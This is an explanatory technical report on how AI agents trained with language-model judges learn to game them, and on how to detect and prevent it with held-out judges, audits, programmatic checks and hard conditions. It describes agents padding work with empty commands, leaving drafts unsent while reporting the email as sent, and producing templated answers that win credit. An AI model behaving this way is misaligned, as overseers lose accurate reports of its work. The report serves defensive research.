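Researchers have seen coding and web agents learn to please the judge without reaching the milestones, although other agents trained on judges' verdicts have really improved. Training can change $f$, the rate at which the judge credits unreached milestones, because $f$ is an average over the kinds of failure an agent produces, and training changes which kinds it produces. The reward formula in the previous section uses a fixed $f$.

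### How the error rate moves

Suppose a judge recognises 95% of reached milestones ($t$ = 0.95). Before training, the agent reaches a milestone half of the time, and the judge credits 20% of its failures. A later version reaches the milestone only 30% of the time, but its failures look convincing and the judge credits 60% of them. Their expected rewards are

$$0.95 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.575 \qquad\quad 0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.705$$

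Training therefore favours the later version, even though it does the job less often. If $f$ had stayed at 0.2, that version would have earned only 0.425. It earns more than the original version once $f$ exceeds about 0.41. Because $t$ is larger than $f$ throughout, the earlier test for whether training rewards the right behaviour does not detect the problem.

The judge doesn't have to change for this to happen. Suppose the agent fails the Email milestone in two ways. Sometimes it never opens the email program, which the judge always marks as a failure. Sometimes it leaves a finished draft on the screen and reports that it sent the email, which the judge credits 80% of the time. Then $f$ is 0.2 if a quarter of the failures are unsent drafts, and 0.6 if three quarters are.

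Teams often validate a judge once. *Weblica* (2026), for example, reports that the judge that rewards its web agents agrees with people 88% of the time. Such a figure measures agreement only on the attempts that people labelled, so it may not hold when the agent starts to fail in new ways.

### Agents that did it

The most direct evidence comes from *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026), in which a coding agent writes a plan with several stages, each with a condition that must hold at its end. Code checks the conditions it can decide, and a judge reads the trajectory to check the rest. Every step in a stage earns a bonus if the stage passes and a penalty if it fails. Code separately penalizes steps that match known kinds of empty activity.

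When the researchers removed that last penalty, the agent soon learned to pad its work with useless repeated commands, and the judge accepted them as evidence of effort. After 30 training steps, it solved 49.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, compared with 56.0% with the penalty. It had started at 44.0%, so removing the penalty eliminated a little over half of the improvement. Some of that loss may come from the padding filling the agent's limited context. The researchers also ran each version only once.

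This happened even though the reward for finishing always outweighed the rewards for stages. A failed attempt could earn at most −0.8 per step and a successful one at least 0.5. But Wang and colleagues use the stage verdicts only when all attempts in a group fail or at least 75% succeed. When all of them fail, a large bonus for finishing can't prevent the problem, because the attempts have the same outcome reward and the agent learns only from the differences between their stage verdicts.

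The other clear case involves verdicts on whole tasks. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small web agent on live websites with different judges. The agent earned higher training rewards with Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge than with GPT-4.1, but its success rate on a separate benchmark was much lower.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a related problem in a model that predicts what an agent's environment will return. The model can raise its score by praising its own predictions without making them more accurate. To counter this, the developers take part of the reward from a rule-based check and hide the model's reasoning from the judge.

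*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that a self-improving agent raised its score by adopting wording that the judge rated higher, while its precision at finding defects didn't change.

Training on a judge's rewards can still improve an agent's real performance. An agent that *CM2* trained on a judge's checklist verdicts scored 12 points higher on ToolSandbox than one that had only imitated examples. ToolSandbox checks its milestones in code, so pleasing a judge couldn't have produced that gain. The unit tests and database checks in the previous section also confirmed real improvements. But most of these runs were short, and longer training on a fixed rubric can undo early gains.

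### When more training makes answers worse

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tracked this decline in models that answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o mini judged each answer against a rubric of nearly 30 criteria on average, and the reward was the share of criteria it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded answers to questions from other benchmarks. The stronger judge's scores never counted toward the reward.

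On the medical questions, both judges' scores for the 8-billion-parameter model rose at first. Around step 240 the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On the science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

Leniency in the training judge wouldn't explain why the stronger judge's score fell, because it would only make the training judge score every answer too high. It also seems unlikely that the score fell because the stronger judge made new errors as the answers changed, since late in training the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit.

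By step 600, the training judge credited about 80% of the criteria that the stronger judge rejected, on both sets of questions. It still credited at least 95% of those that the stronger judge accepted. If the stronger judge's verdicts were correct, $t - f$ had fallen to 0.14 on the medical questions and 0.20 on the science questions.

*Rubric Dropout* studies answers to questions, not agent milestones. Many of its criteria are generic, such as "well-organized", and a fixed template can satisfy them for any question. A milestone such as "Dana has received a message with the PDF attached" is specific to one task, so it is harder to satisfy with a template. But an agent's trajectory is much longer than an answer, so a judge has more opportunities to miss something.

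The rubric can also be at fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one judge and evaluated them with three strong judges from other model families. In some cases the training judge credited criteria that the other judges rejected. In others, even strong judges using the rubric preferred answers that judges without the rubric rated worse overall. A better judge fixes the first problem but not the second, which comes from the rubric.

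### Which mistake the agent finds first

A judge may wrongly credit many kinds of behaviour that the agent never tries. To account for this, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, calculate the "exposure" of each kind by multiplying how often the agent produces it before training by how often the judge credits it.

Suppose that 10% of the invoice agent's attempts end with an unsent draft, which this judge credits 20% of the time, and 0.1% end with a faked entry in the Sent folder, which it credits 90% of the time. The agent then gets false credit for drafts in 2% of all attempts and for faked entries in 0.09%. Although the judge is far worse at spotting the fakes, drafts earn the agent about 22 times as much false credit, so training is likely to reinforce them first.

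Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics questions, with a small model, seven judges and 14 known kinds of empty answer that judges sometimes accept. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of empty answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest rate of false credit in only six.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would learn to exploit it. On hard questions, the model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the less accurate one in only one of three. The more accurate judge did better on ordinary answers but was more likely to accept the particular empty answers the model tended to produce.

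All the exploitation occurred on hard questions, because GRPO gives an attempt a larger adjusted reward when fewer others in its group get credit. If only one attempt in a group of eight gets credit, its adjusted reward is about 2.5, compared with about 0.35 each when seven do. On a hard task, a false credit is often the only reward in the group, so the update reinforces it strongly.

Before these runs, the researchers taught the model to give such empty answers more often, because the untrained model gave them in only 19 of 174,760 responses. Without this preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. Agents probably need less of it, because stopping short of the goal and reporting success is already one of their common failures, and judges often credit it.

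In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to test which of a grader's errors carry over to new questions. Their models answered short factual questions or replied "I don't know". When a grader rewarded wrong answers at random, the models memorised those answers but didn't give similar wrong answers to new questions. This fits the earlier point that random errors mostly cancel out.

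A judge's errors did spread to new questions when they concerned a recognisable kind of question. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. A Llama model trained on its verdicts refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never seen in training. In a later test with a more lenient grader, changing only the verdicts on those 12 answers, out of 750 training questions, raised the refusal rate from 5% to 90%.

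False rejections caused the damage here. If a judge tends to wrongly reject work done in the terminal, a few rejections might teach an agent to avoid the terminal on every task. The problem might not show in the overall figures, because the models' accuracy and refusal rates looked normal for such a strict grader.

### Varying the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. All attempts at the same task are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their scores comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

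The table shows the stronger judge's scores, in percent. "Late" is the average from step 400 to step 600.

| Model and questions | Best, full rubric | Late, full rubric | Late, 30% dropped | Late, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medical | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
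| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. On science, the largest model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric.

Some of the smaller gains may be chance. Almost every setting had a single run, but Yang and colleagues repeated the 4B medical run with half of the criteria dropped. The two runs scored 26.2 and 23.1, and the lower score is no better than the 23.2 with the full rubric. The 8B model's 7-point gain on science is harder to attribute to chance.

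The method also made the judge only slightly harder to satisfy. For the 8B models at step 600, dropping half of the criteria reduced the judge's false-credit rate from about 81% to 79% on medical questions and from 80% to 74% on science. The judge still rewards a false claim that it accepts on every criterion, whichever criteria remain.

Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method, because one copy can stay in the reward when the other is dropped. Dropping similar criteria together added 0.8 to 2.8 points in the comparisons that Yang and colleagues report, although the first pair of 4B medical runs scored lower with grouping (25.1) than without it (26.2).

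Nobody seems to have tried this with agent milestones. Milestone rubrics are often much shorter, and the method always keeps at least three criteria, so a rubric with five milestones could lose only two. Some conditions should also never be dropped. If the rubric sometimes left out the condition that the originals stay in Downloads, an agent that moved them would sometimes still earn full reward.

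*RubricArmor* (2026) points out that methods like this leave a faulty rubric unrepaired, and proposes fixing the rubric before training starts.

### A judge that never supplies the reward

The stronger judge in *Rubric Dropout* did more than reveal the problem. In all six rows of the table, the best score with the full rubric is higher than any late score with dropout. Stopping when the stronger judge's score peaks would have helped more than training on with a varied rubric. (The best of 30 noisy measurements is always somewhat flattering, but the gaps on science are 10 points or more.)

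A held-out judge can be expensive because it runs only occasionally. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 20 times as much as the training judge.

Such a judge can also show that a gain is real. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) used two judges from other model families, which saw a reference answer but not the training rubric. Both ranked every model trained with the rubric above those trained on retrieval signals alone. Withholding the rubric matters because a judge that reads it will miss whatever it omits.

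Another easy check is to grade saved attempts again under stricter instructions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) did this after its judge gave high scores to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Under the new instructions, the judge had to ignore such claims and quote supporting text for each criterion about content, and the scores fell. This check finds only the kinds of exploit that the new instructions describe.

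A held-out judge misses any error it shares with the training judge. In Yue and Vance's study, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. The held-out judge also stops being independent if the team keeps using its scores to choose models and settings, because the team is then selecting for that judge's errors too.

### Updating the judge

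An agent's behaviour changes during training, so a judge can be trained on the new behaviour. *OpenWebRL* trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on 12,500 attempts from its own training runs, using GPT-4.1's verdicts as labels. On 500 other attempts from different stages of training, the new judge agreed with GPT-4.1 89.8% of the time. Agents trained with the two judges reached almost the same average success rate, 68.3% and 68.4%, and the new judge saved about $545 in fees per run. But because its labels came from GPT-4.1, it can't correct GPT-4.1's systematic errors.

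The choice of examples used to recalibrate a judge can matter more than the recalibration itself. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) trained a model to write clinical notes, with a judge supplying the reward, and recalibrated the judge on a few notes per query. These notes came either from the starting model or from the paper's own method, envelope sampling.

| Model | Reference score (0–18) | Notes with a substantive fabrication |
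|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.36 | 71.9% |
| Trained on the original judge | 10.25 | 90.3% |
| Judge recalibrated on the starting model's notes | 10.70 | 90.3% |
| Judge recalibrated on envelope samples | 12.62 | 65.3% |

Recalibrating on the starting model's notes hardly helped, probably because those notes contained too few of the failures that training later produced. This result comes from a single run with older models, but it suggests people who label only an agent's early attempts may be labelling the wrong ones.

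*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) revises the whole reward system every five training steps. A language model reads recent outputs and their scores, proposes changes to the criteria or the scoring, and tests each proposal on the same saved outputs. If no proposal helps, the old system stays. The final models scored 2.1 points higher than the starting model on writing and 4.8 points higher on roleplay. They also beat models trained with four other reward methods, according to all three evaluating judges.

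*DR Tulu* (2025) applies a similar idea to agents that write research reports. It keeps adding rules against exploits that appear during training, according to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026).

All these updates depend on someone or something noticing the exploit, and after a fix the agent may just find another one. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to block one kind of empty answer, and each time the model exploited another kind. The list of empty actions in *Lean4AgenticRL* has the same limit, because it covers only the patterns its designers had thought of.

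### Several judges

Averaging several judges' scores may help little, even though a group of judges seems harder to fool than one. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science rubrics with five judges. Averaging the judges' scores produced a model no better than the one trained with the best single judge. Giving more weight to confident judges and leaving out attempts on which the judges strongly disagreed produced a model that beat those trained with any single judge on both test sets.

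Leaving out disputed attempts could mean that an agent gets no reward for exploring routes the rubric's author didn't foresee, because judges may well disagree most about those routes. The study didn't test this.

Checking for disagreement between judges does not catch errors they share. Yue and Vance also trained two models on a majority vote of five judges. The vote rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 correct answers about former states, and the models then refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

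### People who check during training

A search found no experiment that measured the effect of periodic human audits during training, so their value has to be estimated. Audits are most useful when they check milestones the judge has just credited, because only credited milestones can be false credits. In the example at the start of this section, 17% of the credited milestones were false for the first version of the agent and 60% for the second. A person who checked 30 credited milestones from each version would expect to find about 5 false ones for the first and 18 for the second, a difference that is easy to notice.

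A new exploit is much harder to catch while it is rare. If it accounts for 2% of credited milestones, a sample of 30 has a 55% chance of containing no cases, and a sample of about 150 is needed for a 95% chance of including at least one. Training can also produce new exploits between audits. In two of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second kind of exploit followed the first within 20 steps.

The sample has to be fresh each time. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, developers tuned a judge's prompt until its labels exactly matched people's on 80% of a small set, but they matched on only 51.9% of the full set.

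Auditors should also check some rejected milestones, grouped by the route the agent took. Otherwise they won't notice if the judge's rejections are training the agent to avoid a valid route. They also need access to the files, or they will accept a plausible but wrong total, as the judge does.

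## Which milestones should a program check instead?

A program can read the March total from the budget spreadsheet and compare it with the right figure, so the agent's account of its work doesn't affect the result. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same verdict every time, while a judge's verdict may vary. Shi and colleagues gave Scale AI's production judge three identical copies of one output, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A programmatic check gave all three the same score. In training, GRPO would turn the judge's scores into adjusted rewards of about −1.4, 0.3 and 1.0, as if one copy were much worse than the others.

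A judge can assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether a chart is readable or an explanation makes sense. A program also passes any error its author didn't test for. *VReAct* (2026), a design that combines fixed checks with judges, notes that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness".

A program that checks only the end state can also accept routes that nobody planned for, as a judge can. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) includes 300 tasks in business software that are checked this way. In one example, two customers each order 10 units of a product, the warehouse holds 5, and two suppliers offer the rest at the same price and lead time. A solver works out the lowest possible cost, and the check accepts any final set of records that meets the task's conditions at that cost, whichever supplier the agent chose and whichever customer got the existing stock. This works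 because Rana and Ivanov could write every condition as a formula.

### How close each comes to people

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between checking programs and a language-model judge. It is a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications. Its programs read an application's state from saved files, databases or the application's own interfaces, and make an average of 6.9 checks per task. People labelled 120 finished attempts, and the researchers scored the same attempts with the programs and with a judge, using the same checklist for both.

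| | Checklist items that match people | Whole tasks that match people |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 97.3% | 113 of 120 |
| Judge | 92.2% | 95 of 120 |

The judge picked out the steps most likely to contain evidence and looked at their screenshots. It had trouble with errors that are tiny on screen. In one task, the agent had to type "alpha" and "beta" into two adjacent cells, but typed both words into one. The sheet looks almost right, but a program that reads the workbook can check the contents of each cell. In another case, the decisive error message was in a terminal, where a screenshot captures only part of the log. A judge that could open the files itself might catch some of these errors.

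Before repairs, the programs agreed with people on only 85.2% of the 120 tasks, or about 102, so their lead over the judge was about 7 tasks instead of 18. The repairs depended on a judge. Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks, compared the programs' verdicts with a judge's, and found disagreements in 159. They traced 76 of these to errors in the programs and fixed 68.

One such error occurred in a task where the agent had to import three images into darktable, a photo application, then tag and rate them. The program failed four of the ten items because it looked for the tags in a database file where darktable no longer keeps them, and it treated the resulting error as a missing tag. The judge correctly passed all ten. This method still misses any errors that the program and the judge share.

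The choice of tasks also favours code. Wei and colleagues selected tasks with results a program could inspect, and excluded 17 that needed visual judgement, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the intended boxes. Their result is strong evidence for using code where the application stores the exact answer, but it doesn't show that code would do better on milestones about layout or meaning.

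### Programs that reject every correct solution

Writing a program to check every milestone takes a lot of work, so teams increasingly ask language models to write the programs. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 222 agent tasks. A model received the task and its environment and wrote a checking program. The researchers then ran the program on hidden solutions, which included valid alternatives, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool it.

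Across 19 models, the programs rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the valid ones. The study's main score equals $t - f$. When all the models used the same agent software, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.62. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 0.66 in Claude Code. Both scores are below the *Odysseys* judge's 0.77, but the comparison is rough because the tasks differ and *VerifierBench* includes many solutions chosen to be hard to check.

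The programs did worst on tasks that required checking an agent's interactions or the resulting state, accepting an average of 27.7% of valid solutions. *OpenComputer*'s tested and repaired programs did well on this kind of task, so the advantage of code depends heavily on how carefully someone has tested it.

In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88 to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every solution to a task, right or wrong. One such program had a list of permitted tools that left out a harmless query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Another identified office products by keyword, but its keywords didn't include headphones. The agents that wrote these two programs never got a correct solution to pass their own tests, and submitted the programs anyway.

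In other cases, the tests passed but proved little. An agent checking a fix to Django, a web framework, tested its program only on a change to one file. The program rejected valid fixes in another file.

Better instructions help a model write these programs. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tell the model exactly what evidence its program will receive. If the environment's state and the agent's messages both bear on a requirement, the state takes precedence, because an agent can say it cancelled a booking when it didn't. With the same underlying model, the resulting programs agreed with the official verdicts on customer-service tasks at a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.16 to 0.73 for seven other agent systems.

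The researchers had developed their method partly on those tasks, though. On Terminal-Bench, which they added afterwards, its kappa was 0.47, compared with 0.39 for the best of the other systems. The programs still erred mainly by rejecting correct work.

### One wrong number in 38 documents

Programs can also be far too lenient. Shi and colleagues used coding models to generate 603 programmatic checks for office tasks, all of which gave full marks to the reference answer. For 38 of the tasks, they then corrupted the single most important number in the reference document. None of the 38 programs failed the corrupted document. In 25 cases the score stayed at 1.0. In the other 13 the program detected the error, but averaging reduced its effect, so the total score fell by only 0.4 to 10.7%.

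Scale's programs tend to be too lenient and those in *VerifierBench* too strict, probably because they were tested differently. Scale's programs had to give the reference answer full marks. That requirement removes checks that are too strict, but a program that passes everything also meets it. The models that wrote the programs in *VerifierBench* had no reference answer, so their programs didn't have to accept even one correct solution.

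Shi and colleagues also found checks that reward very little work. Some accept any set of unlabelled numbers that includes the expected ones, and some score a blank template or the unedited original file above 80%.

### Dividing a rubric between code and a judge

Scale's remedy starts from a rubric written by people. When a fixed check can decide an item accurately, the team writes that check in code. They leave the other items to a judge, after an expert has verified that the judge receives the right inputs. Before using a new check, they run it on a faulty result and confirm that the score drops.

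The published agreement between the converted checks and the judge is 99.5%, but it covers only items that the judge passed. A program that always returned "reached" would score 100%. The figure therefore shows that the converted checks rarely reject what the judge accepts, but not that they catch mistakes. The team settled every disagreement by hand, but that can't reveal items that both the judge and the checks wrongly passed.

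Another option is to let the judge decide when to use code. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), the judge writes and runs short Python programs to check mechanical criteria, such as a word count or a forbidden term. It assesses criteria about relevance or reasoning without code.

**A model can extract a value for code to compare.** Some milestones have an exact answer that can appear anywhere in the response and in any wording. For these, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a model to find the value and code to compare it with the expected value. The model can't copy the expected value because it never sees it. In the invoice task, a model could read the March total from a budget with an unpredictable layout, and a program could compare it with the correct total.

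Yu and colleagues tested this on answers to questions about images. They created four kinds of faulty answers, 250 of each, and measured how often the grader gave credit on a criterion.

| Answers | Code compares, expected value hidden | Code compares, expected value visible | Model decides without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No final answer | 11.5% | 15.7% | 15.1% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
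| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% | 21.2% |

Adding code helped only when the expected value stayed hidden. Accuracy on ordinary answers was about 95% in all three designs, so testing only those answers wouldn't have revealed the difference. Answers can still fool the grader when the value is hidden, because a model chooses the value that goes into the comparison. Answers written to do this earned credit on 21.4% of the criteria that used code and 13.7% of the criteria that the model judged directly, although the two sets of criteria asked about different things.

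Models trained with the full method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average across 15 benchmarks than models rewarded only for verifiable answers. The method also adds more detailed rubrics and a different way of combining scores, so the gain can't be credited to the code alone.

**A model writes the rules once.** Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, remove the judge from training altogether. GPT-5.6 Sol receives a description of an environment's actions and feedback, and writes 15 yes-or-no rules as code:

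- five detect new information that bears on the task;
- five detect completed operations or conditions;
- five detect actions that are invalid or have no effect.

A parser then fills in the details of each task, such as which object the agent must find and where it should go. The rules run after every action, without further calls to a model. If the evidence is missing or ambiguous, a rule stays inactive and gives no credit.

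Most of the reward comes from satisfying a rule for the first time, so an agent gains little by repeating an action. The agent also gets the usual reward for finishing. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 7-billion-parameter agent completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 75.0% for ordinary GRPO and 80.3% for the strongest alternative. On household tasks in a text-based world, it completed 94.5%, compared with 83.3% for GRPO and 93.3% for the strongest alternative.

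The main comparison doesn't include a judge that applies the same criteria during training, so it doesn't show how replacing such a judge with rules affects the agent. Both environments also describe their state and the effect of each action in text. Rules like these would be much harder to apply to a desktop agent whose only record is screenshots. And since the rules stay the same throughout training, the agent can keep exploiting any mistake in them.

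### Conditions that override partial credit

The 13 diluted errors in Scale's test came from the scoring formula, so better detection wouldn't have fixed them. In a weighted sum, a wrong headline number can't cost more than the weight of the items that check it. Shi and colleagues recommend making core facts hard conditions, which the result must satisfy to earn any credit. With $G$ equal to 1 if every hard condition holds and 0 otherwise, the score becomes

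$$r = G\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i v_i$$

If the invoice agent gets only the total wrong, it scores 0.8 with equal weights, but 0 if the correct total is a hard condition.

Other systems use less strict versions. Rana and Ivanov award 25 of 100 points for meeting the task's constraints, 60 for the best possible cost and 15 for keeping records properly linked. An agent that breaks a constraint loses the points for cost and linking but keeps partial credit for the constraints it met. A few structural violations reduce the score to zero. In Zou, Chen and colleagues' *Cowork-Gym* (2026), which generates office tasks for training, breaking a red-line rule caps the attempt's score. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* ranks responses by the number of hard rules they satisfy and uses softer principles only to break ties.

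The gentler versions matter in training because scoring every failure 0 often leaves no score differences for GRPO to learn from. If an agent gets the total right in 10% of its attempts, about 43% of groups of eight attempts contain no correct total, so every attempt in those groups would score 0. Capping the scores instead preserves some differences between the attempts.

As with the all-required score, a single false rejection of a hard condition reduces a perfect attempt's score to zero. Hard conditions should therefore have the most reliable check available, which is often a well-tested program.

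### Sorting the invoice task

If the test environment gives access to the files and the mail server, four of the five invoice milestones suit a program.

| Milestone | Checked by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Folder | Program | The files in March and in Downloads |
| Sum | Program | The value in the March row |
| PDF | Program, with a judge if layout matters | The PDF's text and rendered pages |
| Email | Program | Dana's mailbox |
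| Explanation | Judge | The message and the real reason for the cost |

For Folder, the program should compare the files' contents instead of their names, because the worker never said the copies had to keep their names.

A person should work out the correct total for Sum in advance. The program can then compare the cell's value with it, whether the agent typed a number or used a formula. If every agent receives a different budget with its own layout, a model can locate the total before the program checks it.

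The PDF check should accept any file name and compare the PDF with the spreadsheet, not with the correct total, so that an addition error counts only once. Text extraction can miss that the exported figures are too small to read, so a judge should look at the pages if the worker cares about legibility.

Checking Dana's mailbox avoids the problem of faked entries in the Sent folder. On a live account, a judge can't access that mailbox and would have to rely on the agent's mail program and the record of the agent's actions.

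The explanation milestone needs a judge because the right reason can be worded in many ways. A search for the word "insurance" would pass "Insurance cost the same as last month" and reject "the annual policy came due in March". The judge should see the message itself and doesn't need the agent's description of it.

Two rules are good candidates for hard conditions: the originals must stay in Downloads, and only Dana may receive the budget. A program can check both by comparing the state of the computer and mail server before and after the attempt, much as Im's short program flagged database changes that a task hadn't called for.

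### Testing a judge before use

The failures above suggest testing a judge on more than ordinary attempts. Existing projects already do parts of this. Zou and colleagues run each checker on a valid result and on incomplete, malformed and untouched ones. Rana and Ivanov confirmed that doing nothing scored zero on all 300 of their tasks and that the solver's solution scored full marks. These simple tests are worth running, since an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in tau-bench, an older customer-service benchmark. A fuller procedure has five steps:

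1. Collect about 100 reached and 100 unreached milestones from the agent that the judge will assess. Two people should label them separately, with access to the files. Calculate false credit and false rejection separately. If the judge credits 10 of the 100 unreached milestones, its true rate of false credit is probably between 6% and 17%.
2. Take correct attempts and change the route without changing the result. Use the terminal instead of the menu, do independent steps in another order, or choose a different file name where the task allows it. If the judge accepts all of 60 such cases, its rejection rate for routes like these is probably below 5%.
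3. Take correct results and break one thing at a time. Remove one invoice from the folder, change the total by 40 euros, or leave the email as a draft while the agent still reports that it was sent. The verdict on that milestone should change, and the total score should fall by as much as the mistake deserves.
4. Run every case at least three times and count how often the verdict changes. Stable verdicts can still be wrong, so this step can't replace the other three.
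5. Keep some cases aside while adjusting the prompt and use them for a final test. Repeat the procedure after changing the judge's model, its prompt or the rubric.

How the judge fails suggests what to fix. If it rejects agents that took an unplanned route, the milestone may describe a step instead of a result. If it misses broken results, it may not be receiving the evidence, or a program may be better suited to check that milestone. If its verdicts keep changing, taking the majority verdict from several runs can help.

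Programs need the same tests, including the repeated runs. Yin and colleagues screened the official checks of existing benchmarks and excluded 45 of 267 tasks because of faults. In 35 of them, the program counted skipped tests as passes. In another, it gave opposite results when the researchers ran the same correct solution again.
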